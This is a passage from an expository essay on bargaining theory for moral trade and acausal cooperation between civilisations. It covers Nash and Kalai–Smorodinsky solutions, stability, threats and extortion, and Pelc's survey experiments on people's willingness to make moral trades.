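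One rival to Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get from any acceptable bargain. In Tomasik's example it gives the welfarists 33.5 points and the ecologists 88.8, almost the same as under Nash's rule. The two rules differ more when several parties share values. In Treutlein's example, three players divide a surplus of 1, and two of them want the same thing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half of the surplus to what those two want, while Nash's rule gives two thirds. Treutlein thinks half is too little for two players out of three.

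The outcome under Nash's rule therefore depends on who counts as a party. In the example with a majority of three quarters, the majority reaches 0.88 and the minority 0.48 if each set of values counts as a single party, compared with 0.92 and 0.39 if every civilisation counts separately.

### What counts as having no deal

The disagreement point can matter much more than the choice between the two rules. If the ecologists and welfarists had equal chances of winning, Nash's rule would give the welfarists about 61 points instead of 33. For rival factions, their chances of victory determine the disagreement point. A party that can offer something extra can use that as leverage, as Tomasik's staple makers do when they offer to put paperclips inside their staples.

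Civilisations that never meet have no contest to win and no talks that could break down. Treutlein finds it unclear what should serve as the disagreement point in ECL. An obvious candidate is the outcome in which each civilisation pursues only its own values at home. Even then, each kind of civilisation must estimate how much others of its kind already produce for it, and the beliefs that cause the double decrease would lead different kinds to different estimates.

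### Groups that do better by leaving

A bargain that benefits everyone can still fail if a group of the parties would do better on its own. In game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group could improve on by leaving.

Nash's rule can produce an outcome outside the core. Suppose three civilisations with orthogonal values control one region each, and the frontier is spherical. Each gets 1.73 by cooperating. A fourth civilisation with different values and almost no resources then joins. If all four count equally, Nash's rule gives the newcomer 1.01, as much as if it had a whole region, and reduces the others to 1.63 each, so the original three would do better to leave it out.

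Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists if each civilisation's total is the sum of what the regions contribute. However, this result assumes that a group considering leaving expects the others to choose, from the responses that are efficient for themselves, the one that is worst for the group. If the group expects the others to go back to pursuing their own values, there may be no stable outcome.

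A bargain between two parties can hurt a third. Suppose one civilisation builds lakes for its own use, and a second also values them. A third wants forests and persuades the lake builders to plant trees where some of the lakes would have been. The lake lovers are now worse off than if nobody had cooperated. They will refuse any three-way bargain that leaves them below that baseline, but the other two may do better by themselves than in any bargain that makes up the lake lovers' loss. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the pursuit of one's own values as the disagreement point, and he proposes an alternative that guarantees stability.

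Without contact, a group cannot announce that it is leaving. Each civilisation has to work out which group others like it would choose, and Treutlein expects this to make ECL even harder to carry out.

### Why a cheap favour earns little

The core also explains why Alice, in the example from *Universes can specialize*, would give so little in exchange for her QR code in another universe. Suppose the code is worth 100 units of resources to her and takes 1 unit to make. If only one civilisation there could make it, Nash's rule would divide the gain of 99 equally, and Alice would give 50.5 units.

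If two civilisations could make the code, Alice would need only one of them. At any price above 1, the supplier left out could offer to make it for less, so the only stable price is 1, and Alice keeps the entire gain of 99. Nash's rule applied to all three parties would give each of them 33, because it doesn't account for the possibility that Alice and one supplier leave the other out and share the whole 99.

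Many design concessions, like the QR code, have many possible suppliers. For example, almost any civilisation that makes staples could make them red. A civilisation in a universe whose physics suits a product that few others can make could ask for more. This assumes that the suppliers compete. If they instead cooperate because they reason alike, a supplier that considers undercutting the others should expect them to undercut it too, so all of them might keep asking for a lot in return.

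### Threats

A civilisation that can help another at little loss to itself can often harm it at an equally small loss. On a quarter-circle frontier, a civilisation that turns a design 0.1 radian away from another's values loses 0.5%, the same as if it had turned the design towards them. The harm to the other civilisation equals 10% of the most it could get from the region.

Some favours have no harmful opposite that could be used as a threat. If a civilisation wants only red staples, the worst a staple maker can do is make no red ones, which is what it would have done anyway. Civilisations that mainly want to prevent something are the most exposed to threats. A maker that could leave pain out of its designs with almost no loss to its own goals could probably add more pain with as little loss.

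A threat can improve a party's terms even if nobody carries it out. In 1953 Nash proposed a version of his solution in which each party chooses what it will do if there is no deal, to get a better bargain. Suppose one of two equal civilisations threatens to turn its design 0.1 radian away from the other's values. Without a deal, the threatener would have 0.995 and the victim 0.90. Nash's rule now gives the threatener 1.45 and the victim 1.38, instead of 1.41 each. The victim still gains from the bargain in this case, but Treutlein shows that the threat version can leave a party worse off than if everyone had pursued their own values.

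Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's essay on convergence that threats could outweigh the benefits of trade. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. She threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

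They argue that even rare executed threats could destroy most of the value of the future. This could happen if bad things matter more than good ones, if there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad, or if some harms take fewer resources to produce than any benefit that would make up for them. As a rough illustration, suppose two equal civilisations gain 41% by trading on a quarter-circle frontier, and executed threats harm both equally. If resources spent on harm do as much harm as they could otherwise have done good, the gain disappears when threats use 17% of all resources. If they do ten times as much harm, 3.6% is enough, and at a hundred times as much, 0.4% is enough.

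Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. But they have not studied threats closely and do not estimate how common threats would be. They note that there is little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

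Their argument concerns groups that can talk to each other. A civilisation that wants to threaten one it will never meet has to rely on the victim to work out that the threat exists, and has to predict how the victim will respond. Treutlein thinks coercion should not matter in ECL, which involves no explicit threats, but he allows that it might, for the same reason bargaining does. Similarity offers some protection, since a civilisation that decides to make threats has evidence that others like it are making them too. It offers less protection against a civilisation whose own values are hard to harm.

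A potential victim could also adopt a policy of never giving in. A threatener that predicts this correctly has nothing to gain from making a threat, and would lose 0.5% by carrying it out. The policy is hard to keep because a victim can lose very little by giving in. On a quarter-circle frontier, a victim could avoid 10% worth of harm by making a concession that gives the threatener 5% and leaves the victim only about 0.1% worse off. If the threatener can't tell in advance who will refuse, it gains on average by threatening everyone as long as more than one victim in eleven gives in, and the victims who refuse are then harmed because others give in.

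Civilisations could instead calculate fair terms as if nobody had made a threat. If the disagreement point in the example stays at 1 for each side, both get 1.41 however much harm one of them threatens. But with this disagreement point, a larger group can have no stable bargain. Treutlein suggests that Diffractor's 2022 work on threat-resistant bargaining may help with choosing a disagreement point, but he does not assess it.

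*Universes can specialize* mentions a broader agreement in which everyone coordinates to discourage coercion and reward those who enlarge the total instead of seizing power. On Earth a legal system might enforce something similar, though Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all parties would accept one or that it would last. Civilisations that never meet could not observe or punish particular acts, so they could only withhold concessions from the kinds of civilisation they expected to make threats.

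### Refusing to trade on principle

Some parties may reject even a bargain that benefits them by their own standards. Tomasik discusses sacred values, which people think should not be traded for money. Offering money to people who hold such values tends to make them less willing to compromise. They are more willing to give up something sacred in return for something else sacred, so he concludes that compromise with them is possible but can't rely on money alone.

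In an early draft of *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc reports two survey experiments, of more than 4,300 Americans in total, on how willing people are to make such deals. His theory also covers orthogonal values. For example, a vegetarian could give up proprietary software for a year if an open-source advocate gave up meat. But he chose to test deals between political opponents, which he considers the hardest case.

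In the first experiment, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and had met Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposing cause. They could agree with Taylor that both would give their money to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital. When the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties, 86% accepted, compared with 73% when the causes were the two sides of the abortion debate.

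Pelc made the deal less attractive in the second experiment, which he ran in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign. The 2,139 participants were all Democrats or Republicans, and the money would go to the conservation of public parks. Even so, 83% accepted, including 78% of strong partisans and 88% of moderates. The opponent's commitment made almost no difference, although Pelc's model implied that people should be keener to trade with a more committed opponent, whose donation they have more reason to prevent. Agreeing to the trade did not significantly reduce hostility towards the other side.

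These results show that most people don't object to the idea of such a deal, but they are weak evidence about what people would do. The money was imaginary, and participants only had to support a popular charity instead of their own cause, not do anything they thought wrong. Pelc also writes in his introduction that people who judge acts by their consequences are significantly more open to moral trade, but he found only a marginal effect in the first experiment and none in the second.

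Participants in the first experiment also chose their main reason for hesitating.

| Main reason for hesitating | Deal about parties | Deal about abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People should not make deals based on political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| Their own side uses donations more effectively | 12% | 14% |
| The deal would betray their beliefs | 4% | 12% |
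| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Distrust was the most common specific objection to both kinds of deal. Together, however, the two objections of principle made up 18% of answers about parties and 29% of answers about abortion, where they outnumbered distrust. Better ways to check whether a partner has kept its promise would not remove these objections.

Pelc also tried to make the deal seem more normal by telling some participants that members of Congress trade votes. This made them less willing to accept. The effect was stronger among people who judge acts mainly by duties and rules, and absent among those who judge them mainly by consequences. Pelc suggests that the comparison may have reminded people of their reservations about moral compromise, which would fit research on sacred values. They may also have disliked being compared with politicians.
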